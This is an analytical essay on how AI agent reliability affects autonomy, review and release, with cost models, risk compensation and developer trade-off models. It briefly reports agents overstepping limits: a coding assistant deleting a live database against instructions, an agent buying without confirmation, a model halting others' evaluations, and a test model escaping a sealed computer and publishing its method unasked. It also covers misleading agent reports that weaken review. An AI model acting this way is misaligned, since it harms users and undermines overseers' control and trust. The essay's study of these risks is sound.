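Inconsistent errors are also sometimes easier to fix. Suppose an agent reads the total on each invoice correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent between runs. If the company runs the agent three times and accepts the answer that at least two runs agree on, that answer will be right about 94% of the time. That takes the agent past the autonomy threshold in the $100 example, provided the extra runs are cheap. Repetition doesn't help when an agent makes the same error every time, or for actions it should do only once, such as sending an email.

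Consistency could affect release where unequal treatment is itself a problem. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five. Even if it paid the right amount on average, customers it turned down could complain that it had paid others in the same position. An airline might refuse to use such an agent, and a developer that sold only airline agents might have to fix the inconsistency before launch.

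### Knowing when to stop and ask

An agent that predicts when it is likely to fail may warrant more autonomy on some tasks and less on others, even if its overall success rate hasn't changed. Suppose two companies each process 100 invoices, and an uncaught error costs $100. The first company's agent is right 88% of the time, just below the threshold for autonomy, so the company reviews every invoice. The second company's agent is right 92% of the time, so that company reviews none.

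Researchers then teach each agent to flag the 20 invoices it is least sure about:

| | Agent right 88% of the time | Agent right 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy without flags | Review all 100 | Review none |
| Cost without flags | $1,124 | $800 |
| Success rate on the 80 unflagged invoices | 98% | 99% |
| Success rate on the 20 flagged invoices | 48% | 64% |
| Best policy with flags | Review the 20 flagged | Review the 20 flagged |
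| Cost with flags | $801 | $554 |

Both companies save money, but the company with the 88% agent now reviews 80 fewer invoices, while the company with the 92% agent reviews 20 more. A study that measured only total autonomy across both companies would miss much of this change.

The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were much worse at predicting their own failures. One of their metrics measures how often an agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and the flags in this example would score about 0.88. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent tied for the lowest score.

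Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but that is less useful for deciding which outputs to check. An agent that is right on 88% of invoices and reports 88% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a company choose which invoices to check first.

Stopping and asking can also make some products worth releasing, because it allows partial supervision of products that would otherwise have to run unsupervised. The company in the $10,000 example would need a telephone agent to be right on 99.6% of calls, because nobody can usefully review a live call. An agent that is right on 92% of calls is far below that, but if it passes 20 calls in 100 to a person and is right on 99.7% of the rest, the company can use it for those 80 calls.

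Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. A chatbot that had passed the question to an employee would probably have avoided the dispute. Rulings like this give companies a financial reason to demand that a chatbot can pass on such questions before they adopt it.

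### Scope and truthful reporting

Faults in scope and reporting kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, which is the best recent evidence that reliability can stop a release. They may have done so partly because they weaken supervision, which is usually what makes an unreliable agent worth selling.

Suppose an agent is right 85% of the time, an uncaught error costs $100, and a reviewer catches 80% of the agent's errors when its reports are honest. Reviewed use then costs $12.80 per invoice and unsupervised use costs $15, so the company reviews the agent's work. If the reports are misleading and the reviewer catches only 50% of the errors, reviewed use costs $15.50. The company would then save money by not reviewing, even though the agent has become less trustworthy. Research that makes the reports honest would make review worthwhile again, so it could reduce autonomy while improving the product.

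When errors cost more, misleading reports can make the agent not worth using at all. If an uncaught error costs $10,000, the same fall in the reviewer's catch rate means the agent must be right 99.3% of the time to be worth using, up from 98.3%. An agent that is right 99% of the time is therefore worth using with review if its reports are honest, but not if they are misleading.

An agent that goes beyond its assigned task causes a different problem, because the damage is no longer limited to that task. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A company can estimate the cost of a wrongly processed invoice, but it can't easily estimate the damage if the agent may also use an administrator's password to change other records. Someone who reviews only the invoices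 wouldn't notice those changes.

Agents have become better at following rules. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the weakest agent broke a rule in about a third of tasks and the best in about 1%. But developers also give newer agents more access and longer tasks, so a lower violation rate doesn't guarantee less damage. Some violations also look harmless. An airline agent that skips an identity check may be talking to the right customer, but skipping the check would also let a stranger into the account.

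### Limiting the damage of errors

An organisation can also make an agent safer to use without reducing its errors. For systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds recoverability and governability to the four dimensions. Roughly, recoverability is whether people can recover from what the system does, and governability is whether they can control it. According to the review, most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

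Preventing the worst errors is therefore especially valuable. Suppose that of every 1,000 errors an agent makes, 999 cost $60 each and one deletes the company's accounts, which costs $1 million. The average error costs about $1,060, so with the usual costs of review and manual work, the company should review the agent's work until the agent succeeds about 99.4% of the time. If the company takes away the agent's power to delete accounts, the average error costs $60 and the autonomy threshold falls to about 69%. An agent that is right 90% of the time can then work unsupervised, even though it makes as many mistakes as before.

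The use threshold falls as well, from about 86% to 20%, so limiting damage can bring in customers who had rejected the agent. This could affect release if the developer was selling only to those customers. With a general-purpose agent, it is more likely to affect autonomy. Customers can often limit the damage themselves with backups, spending limits and restricted passwords. The benefit could be smaller if they respond by giving the agent riskier work.

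Some damage is hard to limit in this way. A backup can restore a deleted file but not the privacy of a patient whose records an agent has published. For errors like that, the organisation has to restrict the agent's access beforehand or keep a person in charge.

### Proving that software is safe

Mathematical proof can sometimes replace a human reviewer. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

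A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter much whether the system that wrote it is reliable. If Claude fails at nine attempts in ten, the checker rejects the nine failures and accepts the correct proof, so the failures only use up computing time. An agent can therefore work on proofs without a person checking each attempt, even at a success rate far too low for processing invoices.

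The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 small programs used to test the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a mathematical model of a particular kind of computer. They guarantee only that a program finishes normally, without crashing or misusing memory, so an invoice program could meet that standard and still pay the wrong supplier. A person also has to check that the property Claude proves is one that matters.

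For coding agents, proof is most likely to increase autonomy, because programmers can stop checking for the errors it rules out. Proof might also affect release indirectly. Anthropic's researchers argue that the usual defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs, and worries about hacking delayed GPT-6 Astra in August. If proofs made widely used software much harder to attack, a developer might not need to hold back a model like Astra for as long. But 123 libraries are a tiny share of the world's software, so this effect is probably small for now.

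### How to test for a causal effect

To find out whether reliability changes autonomy, researchers would have to make an agent more reliable without changing its capability, then compare what people allow it to do before and after. New models rarely allow this comparison because they are usually more capable as well. For example, human interventions fell as Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled in late 2025, but the staff were also gaining experience and the models were gaining new abilities.

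A randomised experiment could separate these causes. A company could give two groups of users the same coding agent, with the same success rate and default permissions. One group would see warnings on the tasks where the agent was most likely to fail, and the other would see the same number of warnings on randomly chosen tasks. The company would then record how often each group let the agent work without approval, separately for tasks with and without warnings. If reliability affects autonomy, users who see accurate warnings should gradually give the agent more autonomy on tasks without warnings and less on tasks with them.

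If 40% of users would normally let the agent work without approval, the experiment would need about 4,200 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 43%. It would have to run long enough for people to learn whether the warnings were any good. The researchers should avoid telling either group that its version was more reliable, since the announcement alone might change what people allowed.

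Neither Anthropic's data on Claude Code nor the study by Rabanser and colleagues includes this comparison. Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closer. He randomly assigned recruiters AIs of different accuracy and found that they followed the more accurate ones more often. But he varied the success rate itself and told the recruiters about it, and they decided whether to accept recommendations, not what an agent could do without them. A suitable experiment may exist, but Rabanser and colleagues list how users' trust responds to reliability as an open question and call for studies that follow users over time.

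The effect on release is harder to test because nobody can randomly assign launch dates to a developer's flagship models. Instead, a developer could record, before testing, the reliability score below which it would delay a model. Researchers could then compare models that just missed that score with models that just passed. If the two groups were equally capable but the models that missed came out later, reliability would be the likely cause. To have enough cases, researchers would need several years of records from several developers, including scores for models that were never released.

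## Can more reliable systems cause more harm in total?

Reliability research can increase total harm if people respond to it by releasing more systems or by checking them less. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks and it gets 10% of them wrong. Reviewers check 80% of its work and catch 80% of the errors in what they check. Of the 100 errors, 20 are in unchecked work and reviewers miss 16 of the other 80, so 36 get through.

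Now researchers halve the error rate. If the company checks as much as before, 18 errors get through. But it may decide that a better agent needs less checking:

| Share of work nobody checks | Errors that get through at a 10% error rate | Errors that get through at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 18 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 65% | 72 | 36 |
| 80% | 84 | 42 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 |

If the company leaves 65% of the work unchecked, it misses as many errors as it did before the improvement, and if it leaves more unchecked, it misses more. If it also gives the agent 1,500 tasks instead of 1,000, leaving 35% unchecked is enough to bring the total number of missed errors back to 36.

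However, there is a limit to how much improvement in reliability less checking can offset. If researchers cut the error rate below 3.6%, fewer than 36 errors in 1,000 tasks get through even if all review stops. Cutting review also adds fewer errors when reviewers were already missing most of them. Reviewers who caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, would let 89 through before the error rate fell. Halving the error rate would then cut the total to at most 50, however little the company checked.

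A more reliable agent can save a company money even though more errors get through. In the $100 invoice example, an agent that is right 89% of the time is just below the autonomy threshold, so the company reviews its work and about 2 errors per 100 invoices get through. At 91%, the company stops reviewing and 9 get through, but its average cost per invoice still falls from $10.72 to $9. If each uncaught error also costs the company's suppliers more than about $25, the suppliers lose more than the company saves, and the improvement does more harm than good even though it was sensible for the company to stop reviewing.

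*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure takes effect, and the damage it then does. In 2012, a faulty trading algorithm cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. The paper treats this mainly as a failure of deployment, because people had too little opportunity to step in. It argues that existing risk frameworks focus on making models fail less often, a focus that would miss an increase in harm caused by less checking.

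### Evidence from cars, racing and cycling

Risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, occurs when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset new car safety features by driving more dangerously. His data over time suggested that the features had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. Like the suppliers in the invoice example, pedestrians bore some of the extra risk without getting any of the protection.

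The evidence since then is mixed. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) considers the effect especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, who found that accidents per race increased after NASCAR made drivers wear head and neck restraints. Even so, the restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers.

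Bicycle helmets seem to do little to make people ride less carefully. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether they do. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. Cautious people may be more likely to choose a helmet, which could hide some increase in risk-taking in studies that only compare riders with and without one. But the review is a good reason not to assume that every safety measure leads people to take more risks.

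Many later studies of driving also found little or no compensation. But drivers do respond to some risks, since almost anyone would drive more carefully with a metal spike mounted on the steering wheel. They may take years to notice that cars have become safer, so a study that ends soon after a change could miss much of their response.

Trammell suggests that compensation depends partly on how much people gain by taking more risk. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while an airline that flew recklessly would save its passengers only a few minutes. AI agents are probably closer to racing cars than to airliners, because a company that stops reviewing an agent's work can save a lot of money, and a developer that releases a stronger model can overtake its rivals.

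The traffic-safety website Science Serving Society measures compensation by comparing the improvement engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour with the actual improvement. Halving the agent's error rate should cut uncaught errors by 50%. If the company then raises the unchecked share of work from 20% to 50%, uncaught errors fall by only 17%, so the company loses two-thirds of the expected gain. A company could make this comparison for its own agents if it recorded how much work nobody checked before and after each improvement.

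People can also supervise less without changing any setting. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* compares two self-driving cars. One makes 99% of decisions correctly and needs rescuing every day, so its owner stays alert. The other makes 99.99% correctly and needs rescuing once in 100 days, so its owner relaxes. If the alert owner misses one rescue in 1,000 and the relaxed owner misses half, the first car crashes about once in 1,000 days and the second about once in 200, although the second makes a hundredth as many mistakes. People probably don't relax this much, since the recruiter experiment found no clear loss of accuracy with better AI.

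### A better-behaved model with more access

Anthropic has described something close to risk compensation among its own staff. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it called the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose clients may be in more danger than a careless novice's because they hire the expert for harder climbs in more remote places.

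The model showed less than half as much behaviour related to deception as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff used it widely because it was reliable, often with more access and less human interaction than earlier models had. Failures were rare but some were serious. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it also stopped similar evaluations that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, another early version followed an instruction to break out of a sealed-off computer and contact a researcher, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

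Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It hadn't known how risky those versions were when it first let staff use them. Its tests could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. Staff had therefore increased the model's autonomy based on a good record in ordinary work and tests that missed its worst failures.

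This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of reliability, because the model was also much more capable. A more capable model can do more damage with the same access, and its methods are harder for people to follow. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which doesn't show that total harm rose much. Anthropic cited increased uncertainty in a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

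Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected customers and urged them to avoid uses where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. The extra risk therefore came mainly from the autonomy the model had inside the company.

### One developer's choice

Trammell uses a simple model to show how safety work could make a catastrophe more likely even with only one developer. People outside the developer's company first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which represents how capable its AI is, how widely the developer deploys it, or both. The AI either causes a catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The chance that it is safe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, is e^(−*C*/*S*).

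The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if there isn't. Here *k* is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise:

e^(−*C*/*S*)(*C* + *k*)

Raising *C* by a small amount raises the payoff from survival, *C* + *k*, by the same amount. It also cuts the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/*S* per unit, which puts the whole payoff at greater risk. The gain and loss balance when (*C* + *k*)/*S* = 1, so the developer chooses *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is less than *k*, even a little deployment isn't worth the risk, so *C* is zero.

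Once the developer deploys anything, the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)). If *k* is positive, this falls as *S* rises. The table shows the results when *k* is 1, along with two variations on the model:

| Safety work, *S* | Survival if the developer chooses *C* freely | Survival if *C* cannot exceed 3 | Survival if competition fixes *C* at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 22% |
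| 4 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 6 | 43% | 61% | 61% |
| 10 | 41% | 74% | 74% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% | 90% |

When *S* rises from 1 to 2 in this model, the developer goes from deploying nothing to deploying something, which is a release decision. When *S* rises from 2 to 4, the developer raises *C* from 1 to 3 by making its AI more capable or deploying it more widely. Giving the system more autonomy would also increase *C*, although Trammell doesn't list it separately.

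Safety work increases the danger here because it lowers the risk of adding capability, which leads the developer to add more. When *S* doubles, the developer doubles its whole payoff, *C* + *k*, from 2 to 4. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* triples from 1 to 3. Doubling *C* would have kept the danger the same, so tripling it raises the danger. A developer with a *k* of zero has nothing to lose and would only double *C*, which keeps survival at 37% however much safety work anyone does.

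The second column of survival figures is more realistic, because there is usually a limit to how much anyone can gain from using a technology recklessly. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early improvements led more people to fly, but once flying was common, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight.

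In the last column, competition forces the developer to choose the same *C* however dangerous it is, so safety work always helps. People who think release is inevitable therefore have less reason to worry that reliability research will backfire. It is most likely to backfire when a developer was holding back because of the danger.

A deployment that lowers the chance of survival can still be worthwhile by the developer's own standards. As *S* rises from 1 to 4, the developer's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.89. But someone who gets the same benefit from AI and values life without it at 3 would prefer no deployment, because their expected payoff when *S* is 4 would be only 2.83.

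The size of the effect depends heavily on the formula for the chance of survival. With 1 − *C*²/*S*, another form Trammell considers, the chance never falls below two-thirds when *k* is 1. With *S*/(*C* + *S*), the developer gains from every increase in *C* once *S* exceeds *k*, so the chance falls towards zero unless *C* is capped. The model shows that compensation can more than cancel a gain in safety, but it is a poor basis for estimating the danger from any particular AI system.

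Misjudging the danger can matter as much as compensation itself. When the true *S* is 2, a developer that believes it is 4 chooses a *C* of 3 instead of 1, which lowers survival from 61% to 22%. Overstating what a safety technique achieves could therefore do more damage than the technique prevents.

### When competitors use up the improvement

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* starts with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government about it, but a few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

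Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built the app with Robert Trager, explains it through a trade-off between safety and performance. A breakthrough makes a system safer at any given level of performance. It also lets a company increase performance without taking more risk, and companies that want to beat their rivals may do so. If they all do, competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

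This continues only until companies find more performance prohibitively expensive. Further safety work then reduces risk, because they can't practically convert it into performance. The cap of 3 in Trammell's model has a similar effect. Tripling *S* from 2 to 6 leaves survival at 61%, but raising it to 30 increases survival to 90%. A small safety improvement can therefore fail to reduce risk even when a large one would reduce it substantially.

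Safety work may also do the most good at the companies that care least about safety. They already push performance as far as they can, so they can't raise it much further when their systems become safer. A cautious company has held back more, so it has more room to raise performance in response. This assumes that reckless companies adopt the safety improvement, which is likely only if it also makes their products more useful.

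Trammell thinks that, under the right conditions, developers can easily respond to a safety improvement by taking on enough extra risk to outweigh it. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, partly because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance. Trammell's formula is based on improvements of that kind, but many real techniques are narrower. For example, a check that stops a coding agent from deleting databases may not make a far more capable model any safer, so it would give a developer less reason to deploy one than a broader improvement would.

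The boundary on performance may shift, however. A safety improvement could encourage researchers to develop technologies that make higher performance affordable, and companies could then offset some of the safety gain by increasing performance.

### The dangerous valley

Partial safety can also make a system just safe enough for a developer to release. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "dangerous valley problem". It arises because the developer gets much of the benefit from releasing a system but bears only part of any harm.

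Suppose a release would earn its developer $1 billion and be worth another $2 billion to everyone else, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. The developer gains from the release if the chance of a catastrophe is below 10%, but society as a whole gains only if it is below 3%. Any chance between 3% and 10% is in the valley.

If the chance starts at 20%, the developer keeps the system off the market. If research then cuts it to 8%, the developer releases the system, and society can expect to lose $5 billion overall even though the system is much safer. If the research had cut the chance to 1%, society could have expected to gain $2 billion. A safety project can therefore be worthwhile if finished, even if stopping halfway would be worse than never starting.

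The developer in this example knows the risk, but one that underestimates it could enter the valley by accident. Guest and colleagues point out that the problem also affects regulators and anyone else who influences a deployment. It can affect training too, since a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous before its developer offers it to customers.

Reliability work on today's products could lead to such a mistake even if nobody is reckless. A household robot that sometimes injured children wouldn't sell. If its manufacturer fixed that fault, it could sell the robot and use the revenue to build more powerful versions. The fix would help if those versions were dangerous for the same reasons. But if they failed in a new way, and only once they were very capable, years of good results with weaker robots might make the manufacturer too confident. The case for working on today's failures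 therefore depends largely on how closely they resemble the failures of more powerful systems.

Guest and colleagues apply a similar argument to the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft hadn't used the available techniques to prevent it. The misbehaviour made more people aware of alignment problems without causing much harm, while a better-behaved chatbot might have created a false sense of security. The argument works only for failures that are visible and do little harm. An agent that deletes a hospital's records also draws attention to the problem, but the harm far outweighs that benefit.

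*AI Safety* (2024) takes this reasoning to its extreme by comparing AI to a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up and is hurt more badly. If an AI system is certain to fail eventually, and does more damage the more powerful it is, then a safety measure that only delays the failure increases the damage. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but they are very strong. Chalk is worth having if it might get the climber safely to the top, or if she can use the extra time to fix a rope.

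Some harm comes from systems that work as their owners intend. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a more accurate classifier that makes automated surveillance more effective. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", in which a system aligned with someone malicious helps that person do harm. Reliability research makes such a system more useful to its owner, even if the owner checks it just as much as before. Limiting who can get the system would do more to prevent this harm than reducing its error rate further.

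### Do developers hold back enough for this to matter?

A commenter on Trammell's post replied that developers weren't showing much restraint. If developers already release systems as fast as they can build them, the commenter argued, safety work can't lead them to release sooner and only makes the systems safer. Trammell largely agreed about 2024, but expected restraint to become more common as AI became more capable and dangerous.

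The pauses of 2026 weaken this reply. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic has also said it will resume general release of new frontier models when its misuse filters improve, so better filters will lead directly to more deployment, although they concern misuse rather than reliability.

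The filters are meant to allow more deployment, so more deployment alone isn't evidence of harm. Total risk would rise only if Anthropic resumed releases while the remaining danger was greater than the danger from waiting. A developer that sets a strict standard and keeps to it could release more models and still reduce risk. The concern is greater if the standard becomes less strict, or if the tests miss rare failures, as they did with early versions of Mythos Preview.

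Developers have shown much less restraint over internal use than over release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If a developer already uses its best model almost as freely as it can, making that model more reliable should reduce harm within the company. If the developer still checks most of the model's work, better reliability could lead it to check less. The same research could therefore affect release and internal use differently at a single company.

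Even when several developers are holding back, one that underestimates the danger is likely to go ahead first. The commenter thought that much safety work would also help by giving them all a similar picture of the risk, which would make this less likely. Evaluations are the clearest example, since they can show a developer that its system is more dangerous than it thought.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a "rushed reasonable developer" who wants both safety and usefulness. In this model, capability research can make a developer willing to give up more usefulness for safety, because a developer with a very useful system has plenty to spare. Safety research could also make a developer willing to accept more risk in exchange for usefulness. Redwood Research warns that the model fits poorly when a safety measure's political feasibility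 depends mostly on something other than how much it reduces usefulness.

### Choosing safety work that is hard to offset

Trammell advises looking for work that makes systems safer where developers would have used them anyway, without making much riskier uses equally attractive. In the model with *S* at 2, the developer chooses a *C* of 1 and survival is 61%. If a technique raises survival to 90% for any *C* up to 1 but does nothing for more ambitious systems, the developer keeps *C* at 1 and survival is 90%. If researchers instead double *S*, which helps at every level of *C*, the developer triples *C* and survival falls to 47%.

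For agents, this favours improving reliability on tasks that companies already leave unsupervised. Software that prevents a coding agent from deleting files outside its project makes existing use safer, although some users may respond by giving the agent longer jobs. A general increase in success rates gives companies a reason to stop checking many other tasks. The general improvement may still do more good overall, particularly if it prevents more errors than companies miss by checking less.

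Trammell prefers work whose benefits arrive long before anyone can respond by building or deploying more. He also prefers improvements that people underestimate, because people are then less likely to take extra risks in response. A developer has to know about a technique to use it, so publishing honest figures on how little it achieves is usually more feasible than keeping it secret.

A limit on deployment can protect the gain. If *S* doubles from 2 to 4 but a rule keeps *C* at 1, survival rises from 61% to 78%. Guest and colleagues recommend licences for risky systems, so that someone other than the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. They also want developers to be able to change or withdraw a deployment after release, which downloadable models don't allow. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* goes further and recommends moving money from research to policy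 and advocacy if there isn't enough for both.

Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to support work that greatly reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it increases AI's usefulness. Companies already have good commercial reasons to make their products useful, so outside money for that purpose may add little or even replace what they would have spent. The same is true of much reliability research, except where it prevents harm to people who aren't the developer's customers.

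This advice is more useful for catastrophic risks than for ordinary errors. Trammell's model has one deployment, one possible catastrophe and no opportunity to learn from smaller failures. A company that processes invoices can count its errors every month and restore some of the checks if too many get through. The company can also be right to accept a few more errors in return for much cheaper work. Trammell takes no position on how large compensation is for AI. His advice assumes that the only aim is to avoid a catastrophe, but someone who also cares about the benefits of AI would sometimes accept a little more risk to get them.
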